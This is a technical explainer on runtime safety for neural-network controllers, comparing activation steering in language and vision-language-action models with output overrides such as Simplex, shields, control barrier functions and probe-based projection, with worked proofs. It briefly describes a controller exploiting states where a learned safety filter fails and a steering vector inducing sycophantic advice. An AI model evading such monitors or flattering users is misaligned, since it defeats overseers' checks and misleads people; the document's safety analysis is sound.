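# Acting on hidden representations versus overriding outputs for runtime safety

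## Where a runtime safety mechanism can act

Runtime safety mechanisms keep a machine's behaviour acceptable while it operates, supplementing the training that shaped it beforehand. They matter most when the machine runs on a neural network, because nobody can yet predict from the billions of numbers inside a trained network what it will do in a new situation. Activation steering changes the network's internal activity partway through a computation to change its decision. Output override leaves that activity alone and blocks, corrects or replaces the decision before it takes effect. Engineers have overridden controllers for decades, while steering is a few years old and comes mostly from research on chatbots.

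Each layer of a neural network takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer before it, transforms it and passes on the result. The vector at an inner layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that define the transformations, while hidden states vary with the input. A runtime safety mechanism can therefore edit hidden states without retraining the network.

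Robots and chatbots increasingly run on the same kind of network, and in one case they started from the same model. Llama 2 7B, an open language model from Meta with seven billion weights, was trained further in different ways to become the core of a well-known robot controller and the chatbot in some of the best-known steering experiments. One can therefore trace a decision through the same 32 layers to either a motor command or a sentence.

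### From camera to motor

The robot controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) write such a model as $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$ given the observations so far and the instruction $l$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. They explain that modern VLAs share a visual encoder, a language model as backbone, and a decoder that turns the backbone's output into commands.

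The model in *OpenVLA* (2024) takes an image from a single camera and a text instruction, such as "put eggplant into pot", an example from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Two vision encoders process the 224-by-224-pixel image and together produce 256 vectors, one for each patch. A small projector network maps these vectors into the space where Llama 2 represents words, and they join the instruction's tokens (word fragments) in one sequence, which passes through 32 layers. Each layer produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at every position, according to *ROCKET* (2026), so the image positions alone account for about 33 million numbers across the layers. The model's final output is seven numbers.

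OpenVLA generates seven tokens for each robot action and decodes them into three numbers for movement, three for rotation and one for the gripper (*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, 2026). Its developers divided the range of each action dimension into 256 bins and assigned the bins tokens by overwriting the 256 least used entries in Llama's vocabulary. The model produces about six actions a second on one consumer graphics card.

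A mechanism can read at every stage of this path and write at nearly every stage. It can alter the instruction or the image before the model processes it, and it can read the hidden state at any layer and change it before the next layer runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) did this by setting selected neurons in OpenVLA to a fixed value, and the change carried through the remaining layers to the action tokens. The paper also listed the tokens that each neuron's output favours most. Action tokens appeared at every depth, though most often in the last layer, so no single layer stands out as the place where the model converts the task into motion.

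After decoding, a mechanism can compare the seven numbers with the arm's measured position and speed, and send the motors a different command. Once the command has been sent, the mechanism can no longer change it. The first difference Li and colleagues give between VLAs and chatbots is that no content filter can undo a motion that has already happened.

Newer VLAs space these opportunities differently. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches an action network to a frozen backbone of 552 billion parameters. The backbone runs once and supplies features of 5,120 numbers per token. The action network then turns random noise into a chunk of future commands in four steps, which takes a median of 216 milliseconds on a simulated kitchen benchmark. On another benchmark, LIBERO, the chunk holds 16 commands, and the robot carries out eight before the model takes in a new image. Robots typically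 execute such chunks open-loop, meaning without new observations along the way (reviewed in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, 2026).

A change to the backbone's hidden state has to be right for eight commands at once, because the backbone will not run again until the robot has finished them. An override can check each command against new sensor readings. The safety filter in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) works this way, adjusting the VLA's action at each time step before the robot executes it. However, a frozen backbone is stable to read from, because a classifier fitted to its features will still receive the same features for the same image no matter how often engineers retrain the action network.

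### From prompt to text

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, put the path through a language model into three equations:

$$x_0 = E(s), \qquad x_{t+1} = \ell_{t+1}(x_t), \qquad y = U(x_T)$$

$E$ turns the prompt $s$ into vectors, each layer $\ell$ turns one hidden state into the next, and $U$ turns the hidden state after the last layer into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here $t$ counts layers. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs through the layers again to pick the next one. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 passes, and a safety mechanism can intervene in each pass.

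*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) sorts interventions by what they change: the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings that enter the first layer, the activations, or the decoding step that picks the next token. A runtime mechanism can act on any of these except the weights, which are changed in training.

Intervening during decoding is an in-between case because it corrects an output that is still being generated. A decoding method leaves every layer unchanged and uses an external evaluator to reweight the token probabilities. Cheng and Amo Alonso point out that consulting the evaluator can slow generation. The evaluator also has to judge unfinished sentences, which is harder than judging complete ones. A safety mechanism can similarly intervene between the four steps of an action network like the one in ScaleVLA, while the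 chunk of commands is still partly noise.

After the model finishes generating, a separate checker can read the complete reply and withhold or replace it. Whether this happens before the reply takes effect depends on the product. If words appear on the user's screen one by one, the user will have seen most of them before the complete reply can be checked. If the reply is a command to another program, the check only has to finish before the program runs it.

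### What reads and what writes

These points of access combine into four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Reads | Writes | On a robot arm | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Hidden states, or nothing | Hidden states | Raise neurons that go with "slow" | Add a vector that goes with refusal |
| Correction during generation | The unfinished output | The next piece of output | Adjust a half-formed chunk of commands | Reweight the next token's probabilities |
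| Runtime assurance and output filters | The proposed output and the outside situation | The output | Replace a command that leads to a collision | Withhold a reply that a checker flags |
| Mixed designs | Hidden states | The output | Latent safety filter | Probe that triggers a block |

Activation steering usually works by adding a steering vector, the difference between the mean hidden states of two sets of examples. Let $P$ be a set of texts that show some property and $N$ a set that lack it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) gives the vector at layer $l$, and its use on a new hidden state, as

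$$\delta_l = \bar{h}_l^{P} - \bar{h}_l^{N}, \qquad h'_l = h_l + \alpha\,\delta_l$$

where $\bar{h}_l^{P}$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$ over the texts in $P$, $\bar{h}_l^{N}$ is the same average over $N$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. The subtraction should cancel whatever the two sets have in common and leave the property. In practice the sets often differ in length, wording or answer format as well, and then the vector carries those differences too.

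Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, guard against this by pairing the examples. Each pair uses the same multiple-choice question and differs only in the answer letter at the end, where the hidden state is recorded for the average. One of their vectors captures sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with a multiplier of 2 and asked about eating only dessert for every meal. The model called this a great idea, but advised against it when they subtracted the vector instead.

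This recipe reads nothing at runtime, so it changes the hidden state in the same way whether or not the text needs it. This is Cheng and Amo Alonso's main criticism of most steering. Their method first reads the hidden state with a probe and leaves it alone if it is already in the allowed range.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from a hidden state. In the linear form that Cheng and Amo Alonso use, $f(x) = \nu(W^\top x)$, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $\nu$, such as one that turns it into a probability. For Llama 2 7B, the probe has 4,096 weights. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a technique that uses a single direction both to classify a hidden state, by projecting the state onto it, and to steer the model,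 by adding it to the state.

Runtime assurance does not use the controller's hidden representations. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) define it as a mapping from the state of the physical system and a desired input to an actual input, which should stay as close to the desired one as safety allows. The desired input comes from a capable but untrusted primary controller, and the definition is the same whether that controller is a neural network or a human pilot. In many designs, a simple, trusted backup controller supplies the replacement input.

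The mapping needs the state of the world as numbers, and no sensor directly measures whether a bag is about to spill. Latent safety filters try to solve this with a world model, a network that learns a compressed description of the scene and predicts how that description will change after a given action. The filter uses the description to judge danger, then overrides the robot's action in the usual way. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares replacing the action with one from a separate safety policy against sampling several safe actions and taking the one nearest to the original. The language-model counterpart is a probe with a threshold, and the system withholds the reply when the probe's score crosses it.

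Terms for runtime safety mechanisms can mislead because their meanings vary by field. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) warns that roboticists use "shielding" for any online filter on actions, while in formal methods a shield can mean a controller computed from a logical specification. A "supervisor" for a language model is often just another model that criticizes the output and has no safety certificate.

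### Origins

Overriding outputs is the older approach. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the Simplex architecture, which switches from the primary controller to a backup before recovery becomes impossible. It was meant for industrial software that people were afraid to upgrade. Its consistency rules cover only externally observable events, not the controllers' internal states, so programs that work quite differently inside can satisfy the same rules. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where the three worked, lists the F-22 and F-35 fighter aircraft among the later applications and describes the principle as "to use, but not depend on" the complex component. Control barrier functions (CBFs) provide a test that each action must pass if the system is to stay in its safe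 set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces them to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s, a first definition under that name in 2007 and the modern form in 2014. Shields, which permit only actions from which the system can still stay safe, date back to a 2015 paper by Bloem and colleagues, cited in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) extended them to systems that learn by trial and error.

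Activation steering in its present form dates from 2023, when Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a running model's activations. Unlike the two forerunners they name, from 2020 and 2022, this method doesn't need optimization to find each change. Häon and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2025. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) pushed a VLA's hidden states toward those of successful runs, and *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) added feedback through a learned controller that adjusts the neurons over time.

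### Three questions for the evidence

Runtime safety mechanisms differ in what they guarantee, about which quantity, and under which assumptions. Nearly every proof in this field gives a conditional guarantee, one that holds only if stated assumptions hold. Hobbs and colleagues call a runtime assurance mechanism "assured" when it keeps the whole system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, and they say it no longer holds if the real machine departs far enough from the model. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that their method brings hidden states into a region defined by a probe. Extending this guarantee to the text takes further assumptions, which they describe as strict. The guaranteed quantities also differ in whether they can be checked independently. One example in Hobbs and colleagues is a separation of 30 metres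 between two aircraft, which anyone can measure afterwards with an independent instrument, but there is no such instrument for checking a probe's score.

A runtime safety mechanism that still works with a new model may not work for new hazards or new tasks. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a shield depends only on observed inputs and outputs, a simplified model of the environment and the specification, so the learner underneath it can be replaced. A steering vector belongs to one layer of one network, and whether it works in another has to be tested. The shield looks weaker against new hazards, since someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. A probe might detect a danger that no engineer wrote down if the network represents it, but this needs experimental support. New tasks complicate overrides in particular. *Intervention-Robust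 VLA* points out that a filter's corrections can push the robot away from the behaviour in its demonstrations. The override leaves the weights alone but changes what the camera shows next, so a filter can keep an arm safe while making it perform its task less well.

Hobbs and colleagues argue that with runtime assurance, verification does not get harder as the primary controller grows, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. Someone must still verify the monitor, the backup controller and the model of the machine. This can be a lot of work for an aircraft, but it does not include checking a neural network with billions of weights. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B has only 4,096 weights, so its arithmetic is easy to check. But whether its score tracks harm also depends on the layers that produce the hidden state, and on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

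## What can be proved about overriding an action

Proofs about output override nearly always show that a machine which starts inside a certain set of states never leaves it. This safe set contains the states from which the machine, with the controls it actually has, can go on obeying the rule forever. It is smaller than the allowed set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the allowed set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

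In symbols, a set $S$ inside the allowed set is invariant if

$$x(t_0)\in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in S \quad \text{for all } t\ge t_0$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$: positions, speeds and whatever else the model of the machine tracks. Invariance depends on the controller as well as the machine. A car 100 metres from a wall is safe with a driver who brakes and unsafe with one who doesn't. The Simplex architecture, shields and control barrier functions (CBFs) are three ways to find an invariant set and make an arbitrary controller respect it.

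All three concern safety in the narrow sense that bad things do not happen, a definition that Ames and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1977. It does not require that good things eventually happen, so a robot that never moves is usually safe even though it is useless.

### Simplex

Lui Sha set out the idea behind Simplex in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

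Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting to show what can be proved about overriding. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. It then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore always correct, whatever takes the place of the fast program, which Sha notes could even be a person.

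A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell from the command alone whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks the state the command would leave the machine in. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, Simplex allows the command, even if it is incorrect.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, state the condition exactly. Let $B$ be the set of bad states. The safe set $R$ that belongs to a particular backup controller, which they call its recoverable region, must satisfy

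$$R\cap B=\emptyset, \qquad \mathrm{Reach}_{b}(R)\subseteq R$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}_{b}(R)$ contains every state the machine can ever get to from $R$ with the backup in charge. In each control cycle, the switching logic computes all the states that could result from the primary controller's command. If they all lie in $R$, it passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the machine is in $R$ at the start of a cycle. If the switching logic passes the primary's command, it has already computed that the next state lies in $R$. If it sends the backup's command, the next state lies in $R$ because the backup always keeps the machine in $R$. So a machine that starts in $R$ stays there and never reaches a bad state, since $R$ contains none.

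Take a robot driving towards a wall at 4 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², the switching logic checks every 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller simply brakes as hard as it can. Stopping from speed $v$ takes $v^2/(2\cdot 2)$ metres, which is 4 metres here, so one might think the backup can wait until 4 metres are left. That is too late. The primary controller may accelerate at full power until the next check, and the rule has to allow for it:

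$$d_{\min} = \underbrace{4(0.1)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\,(0.1)^2}_{0.41\text{ m before the next check}} + \underbrace{\frac{(4+0.2)^2}{2\cdot 2}}_{4.41\text{ m to stop}} = 4.82\text{ m}$$

The backup must therefore take over with at least 4.82 metres left. The extra 0.82 metres allows for the worst the primary controller could do in the tenth of a second before the next check. Checking every hundredth of a second would cut this margin to about 0.08 metres. If the check also takes the proposed command into account, 4.40 metres is enough when the primary proposes to hold its speed.

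For a robot and a wall, $R$ can be written as one formula. For complicated machines, Hobbs and colleagues describe a way to avoid computing all of $R$. The filter simulates the backup from the state the proposed command would produce. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a small set that engineers already know to be invariant, such as standing still. An aeroplane can't stand still in the air, so its small set might be a circle it can fly indefinitely. Simulating one path is usually feasible when computing the whole region isn't, but longer simulations are more sensitive to noise.

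### Shields

A shield applies when the world can be described with a finite number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* treats safety as a game between the environment and the system. The environment picks what happens next, within the limits of a simplified model called an abstraction, and the system then picks an action. The system wins if the game never reaches a forbidden state.

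A computer solves the game backwards. It starts with $W_0$, all the states that are not forbidden, and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force a loss:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,g\in W_k : \text{for every observation } l \text{ some action } a \text{ gives } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_k\,\}$$

Here $\delta$ gives the next state. Because there are finitely many states, the removals eventually stop, and the remaining states form the winning region $W$. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a state in $W$.

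Consider a cart on a track of numbered cells. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2 and changes by at most one per step. The new speed is then added to its position, and cell 6 and everything beyond it is forbidden. At cell 5 and speed 2, the cart can at best slow to speed 1, which takes it to cell 6. The computer removes that state in the first round. In the second round it finds nothing more to remove, because every other state still has a way out. The shield's rules near the edge are then:

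| Speed | At cell 3 | At cell 4 | At cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything | Anything | Stay stopped |
| 1 | Brake or hold speed | Brake or hold speed | Brake |
| 2 | Brake | Brake | Already lost |

From cell 3 at speed 1, accelerating would put the cart at cell 5 with speed 2. Cell 5 is permitted, so a filter that checked only the next step would allow this, leaving the cart with no safe move. The shield forbids accelerating here. In cells 0 to 2, it forbids nothing.

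Unlike in the cart example, the environment has choices in the paper's own example, a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second drains out, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds at the fastest inflow would add 6 litres if nothing drained.

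*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves that a system with a shield built this way can violate the specification only after the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out. It also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action the shield forbids, there is an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which allowing that action would create a real chance of a violation no matter what the controller did afterwards. Simplex does not guarantee minimal interference, because a poor backup makes its region small.

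The shield can give the controller a list of permitted actions or correct the action after the controller has chosen it. Correcting afterwards works even with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield selects the highest-ranked safe one.

### Control barrier functions

Most robots have continuous positions and speeds, so their possible states can't all be listed in a table. Hobbs and colleagues point out that switching abruptly from the primary controller to full brakes can also wear out motors and jolt passengers. A control barrier function (CBF) instead changes the command only as much as safety requires.

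The method starts with a function $h$ that defines the safe set $C=\{x: h(x)\ge 0\}$ and is zero on its boundary. The machine follows $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command, $f$ describes how the state changes without it, and $g$ describes its effect. According to Nagumo's theorem, if the gradient of $h$ is not zero at any point on the boundary, $C$ is invariant exactly when $h$ is not falling at any point there. This is because $h$ must fall through zero for the state to leave $C$.

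Nagumo's condition applies only at the boundary itself, where it is rather late to start correcting. The modern condition applies everywhere in the set:

$$\dot h(x,u)=\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\;\ge\;-\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. In the simplest case $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$ with a positive rate constant $\gamma$. Then $\dot h\ge-\gamma h$, so $h$ can shrink no faster than exponential decay:

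$$h(x(t))\ge h(x(0))\,e^{-\gamma t}\ge 0$$

The machine may approach the boundary but can't cross it. On the boundary, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's.

The function $h$ is a CBF if at every state some available command satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues' main theorem is that a controller keeps $C$ invariant if its commands satisfy the inequality and vary smoothly enough with the state. If a gust pushes the machine out of $C$, the same inequality forces $h$ to rise again, which brings the machine back. Conversely, they prove that if some controller can keep a closed and bounded $C$ invariant, then $h$ is a CBF on $C$, so the condition does not rule out sets that another method could have protected.

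To filter a command $u_{\text{des}}$ from the primary controller, the CBF filter solves

$$u^*=\arg\min_u \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\gamma h(x)$$

This is a quadratic program because the objective is a squared distance and the constraint is linear in $u$. With a single constraint and no limits on $u$, the solution has a closed form.

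For example, a robot 2 metres from a wall might have a required margin of 0.5 metres, a rate constant of 1 and a command that sets its speed directly. Then $h = 2-0.5=1.5$. Driving at speed $u$ towards the wall gives $\dot h=-u$, so the condition is $-u\ge-1.5$, or $u\le 1.5$ m/s. The filter cuts a command of 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s and leaves a command of 1 m/s unchanged. If the primary's command stays at 2 m/s, the limit falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot never reaches the margin. After one second, it is about 0.55 metres from the margin and its speed limit is about 0.55 m/s.

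A larger rate constant lets the robot keep its speed for longer before braking. Designers can choose whichever value they prefer, as long as the brakes can slow the robot quickly enough.

Simplex and barrier methods can also be combined. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, an older method related to CBFs, to find the region from which a Simplex backup can recover. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) uses CBFs on a jet, the VISTA F-16.

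### Computing the largest safe set

All of these filters are only as permissive as the safe sets they use. A tiny safe set is easy to prove things about but makes the robot useless, so it helps to know how large the set could be.

Let $\rho(x)$ measure the margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the wall, with negative values for a crash. A reachability value function gives the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

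$$V(x)=\max_{\text{controls}}\;\min_{t\ge0}\;\rho(x(t))$$

The system can avoid the crash forever from state $x$ if and only if $V(x)\ge0$. The states with $V(x)\ge0$ are therefore the largest possible safe set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel.

The robot that brakes at 2 m/s² does best by braking at once, so $V=d-v^2/4$, where $d$ is its distance from the wall and $v$ is its speed towards it. At 4 m/s and 4.82 metres, $V$ is 0.82. Another tenth of a second of full acceleration would reduce $V$ to exactly zero, so the Simplex rule had to act at 4.82 metres.

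For machines without such a formula, a computer can work backwards in time steps. If $F(x,u)$ is the next state, then

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{\rho(x),\;\max_u V\big(F(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

The computer starts with $V=\rho$ and applies this rule until the values stop changing. This is the shield's backward computation with numbers instead of "won" and "lost". For the cart, if $\rho$ is the number of cells left before cell 5, the lost state at cell 5 and speed 2 has value −1. The continuous-time version leads to a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and Hobbs and colleagues list solving it numerically among the standard ways to find safe sets.

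The grid becomes too large as variables are added. With 50 grid points per variable, a system described by one position and one speed needs 2,500 points, and a system with six variables needs about 16 billion. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so it would need about $6\times10^{23}$ points.

Other methods find a smaller set with less computation. Ames and colleagues replace the best possible control with one fixed manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard, and take the worst margin along that path. Under mild conditions, the result is a CBF. If the dynamics are polynomials, a computer can also search for a polynomial $h$ and algebraic evidence that it meets the CBF conditions, as researchers have done for lane keeping and cruise control. Training a neural network to approximate $V$ is another option, but it weakens the proof.

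### Why the primary controller can be anything

The Simplex induction does not depend on how the primary controller works. At every step, the machine executes a command that the filter either checked or supplied, and the proof covers both cases for every command the primary could send. The same is true of a shield, which permits only actions that lead into $W$, and of the quadratic program, whose solution satisfies the constraint regardless of where $u_{\text{des}}$ came from.

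People were the first components that were hard to verify. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump as a whole has to be safe even though nobody can verify the patient. Sha and colleagues proved in 1995 that three computers running a version of Simplex could together tolerate an unlimited number of application-level errors in the complex controller's software. They also built a single-computer demonstration in which Simplex balanced an upright pendulum, and invited the audience to put arbitrary bugs into the control program while it ran.

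The filter does need protection from the primary controller's software. Sha requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. A runaway program could use up the processor and leave the filter no time to act, so Sha and colleagues suggest giving the safety component higher priority. These are ordinary systems engineering measures, but the claim that the filter works with "any controller whatsoever" assumes they are in place.

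### What the proofs do need

The proofs hold for any primary controller because they make strong assumptions about the rest of the system. They require an accurate estimate of the state, a model of the dynamics with bounded error, a formal definition of the hazard, enough actuator authority (the power to change the motion in time) and a safe fallback. If any of these is missing, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the machine.

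Every formula above assumes that the state $x$ is known. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a wrong state estimate could affect the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system. If the navigation unit failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground instead of away from it, so the filter itself would cause a crash. The aircraft therefore also runs integrity checks, and the requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting subsystem has failed.

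Errors in the model of the dynamics are harder to notice, because the robot can crash even when the software works as designed. Suppose the floor is wet and the robot from the Simplex example brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the model assumes. The backup takes over on time, when the robot is 4.41 metres from the wall and moving at 4.2 m/s, but the robot still hits the wall at 2.1 m/s. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance $w$ to the model and require the safety condition to hold for every $w$ within some bound. If the robot near the wall might drift towards it at up to 0.2 m/s, the CBF condition becomes $u+0.2\le1.5$ and the speed limit drops to 1.3 m/s. This works as long as the bound is right. A generous bound restricts the robot more than necessary, but the disturbance may exceed a tight one when the floor is wet.

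Shields have the same weakness. The shield permits opening the valve when the water tank's level is 93, but if the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, the tank can overfill within three seconds.

Defining the hazard gets harder when there is more than one. Hobbs and colleagues discuss aircraft with separate filters to prevent hitting the ground and leaving a permitted zone. If both are about to happen, the system may avoid the ground first and leave the zone in the process. This can happen even if each filter has a valid proof, because the overlap of two invariant sets need not be invariant. Staying in one set may require climbing straight ahead, while staying in the other requires turning. Engineers can compute a single safe set for both hazards, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that integrated designs cost much more and take longer.

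The simplest version of the quadratic program, which Ames and colleagues state for commands of unlimited size, can fail when actuators have limits. If the robot is 10 metres from its margin and the rate constant is still 1, the condition allows a speed of 10 m/s, but brakes of 2 m/s² need 25 metres to stop from that speed. The problem is that $h$ measures distance and ignores speed. A better choice is $h=4d-v^2$, where $d$ is now the distance to the margin. This $h$ is positive only when the robot can still stop in time. Full braking then satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so the quadratic program always has a solution. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of function for a spacecraft approaching an object.

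The backup controller has to work from every state in which the filter might switch to it. Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately flawed backup that should keep a number between −3 and 8. It can steer the number up or down, but from 5 upwards it leaves the direction unchanged. If the filter switches to this backup when the number is at 6 and rising, the number rises past 8. Their method can at first verify only the range from −1 to 2. At runtime it extends this range to 4, then has to repair the backup with two "down" commands before it can include 6. They criticize many papers on Simplex for assuming a verified backup, and say that skipping the verification loses all the guarantees the architecture is supposed to provide.

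A shield or a CBF with an explicitly computed safe set needs no separate backup controller. But a safe action must still exist in every state it lets the machine enter, which is the same requirement in another form. Stopping is usually safe for a wheeled robot, but it's less clear what a safe action would be for a robot holding a pan of hot oil over someone's arm.

### When part of the filter is learned

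A neural network inside the filter does not always spoil the proof. It depends on whether the network proposes or judges.

Hobbs and colleagues describe filters in which a black-box controller, possibly a neural network, proposes the backup plan. A monitor simulates each new plan and accepts it only if the path stays in the allowed set and ends in a set known to be invariant. If a plan fails this check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. A bad controller makes the filter more cautious because fewer plans pass, but the full safety guarantee still holds under the same five assumptions as before. As in Sha's sorting example, an untrusted program does the difficult work and a simple one checks the result.

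Engineers can train a network to judge safety by serving as $h$ or $V$. The CBF theorem applies to any suitable $h$ that satisfies the inequality at every state in the set, but training only pushes the network to satisfy it at the states in the training data. The machine is therefore guaranteed to stay safe if the network satisfies the inequality everywhere, but nobody has established that it does.

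An error bound recovers part of the proof. If the learned value $\hat V$ is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true $V$, then every state with $\hat V\ge\varepsilon$ is in the largest safe set. The filter can use $\varepsilon$ as a buffer, provided the backup action is also correct. But the bound has to hold at every state, and sampling states isn't enough to prove that it does.

Testing supports a weaker statement. If 10,000 randomly drawn states all satisfy the inequality, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 states drawn the same way violate it. This would be good evidence for many purposes, but a primary controller does not visit states at random. It may repeatedly reach the states where the learned filter is wrong, either by accident or because training rewarded it for doing so. The statistical version therefore loses the most valuable feature of the original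 proofs, which is that they hold for any primary controller.

A shield's model of the environment can also be learned. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the Markov decision process behind the shield, which is a table of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies shields that guarantee a probability of staying safe. A shield computed from a learned model can be exactly correct for that model, but it protects the real machine only to the extent that the learned probabilities are close to the true ones.

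Engineers can also apply the CBF inequality to a language model's hidden states. The dynamics are then the network's own layers, which are fully known, so most of the error in modeling the dynamics disappears. However, the definition of the hazard, which for the robot was a distance to a wall, now has to be learned.

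## What can be proved about changing a hidden state

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering from control. Steering pushes a hidden state in a direction associated with the wanted behaviour, with no guarantee that the push is large enough. Control moves the hidden state into a region specified beforehand, with a proof that it will end up there. Most activation steering, including the vector addition used by Turner and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, does not count as control by their definition.

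A few methods achieve control or come close. Their theorems are short and, apart from some details, sound. But the theorems are all about hidden states, which cause harm only once the network turns them into text or motion.

### Projecting onto the region a probe allows

Cheng and Amo Alonso's method, LiSeCo, defines the region with a linear probe at each layer. Let $x$ be the hidden state and $w$ the probe's weights. The probe uses an increasing function $\nu$ to convert the raw score $w^\top x$ into a value such as a probability, so keeping the probability at or below $\alpha^{\max}$ is equivalent to keeping the raw score at or below $c=\nu^{-1}(\alpha^{\max})$. If $\nu$ is the logistic function and the designer allows a toxicity probability of at most 1%, $c$ is about −4.6.

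The task is to find the smallest correction $\theta$ for which $w^\top(x+\theta)\le c$. Any correction has a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds nothing to the score, because its product with $w$ is zero, and it makes the correction longer. So the smallest correction points along $w$ and goes just far enough to reach the limit:

$$\theta^*=\frac{c-w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\,w \quad\text{if } w^\top x>c, \qquad \theta^*=0 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

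A lower limit works the same way. Cheng and Amo Alonso derive the formula from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for optima under constraints. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) use the right-angle argument to prove an equivalent theorem in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. The formula is correct in LiSeCo's main text, but the proof in its appendix has $\nu$ where it should have $\nu^{-1}$. With a limit of 1%, the appendix version would leave hidden states at a toxicity probability of 62%.

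Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, the probe's weights are (3, 4) and the highest allowed score is 5. The hidden state (2, 1) has a score of $3\cdot2+4\cdot1=10$. The squared length of the weights is 25, so

$$\theta^*=\frac{5-10}{25}\,(3,4)=(-0.6,\,-0.8)$$

The new state is (1.4, 0.2), with a score of exactly 5. A fixed steering vector of (−0.3, −0.4) would lower every score by 2.5. It would leave this state's score at 7.5, still too high, and would needlessly lower a score of 4 to 1.5.

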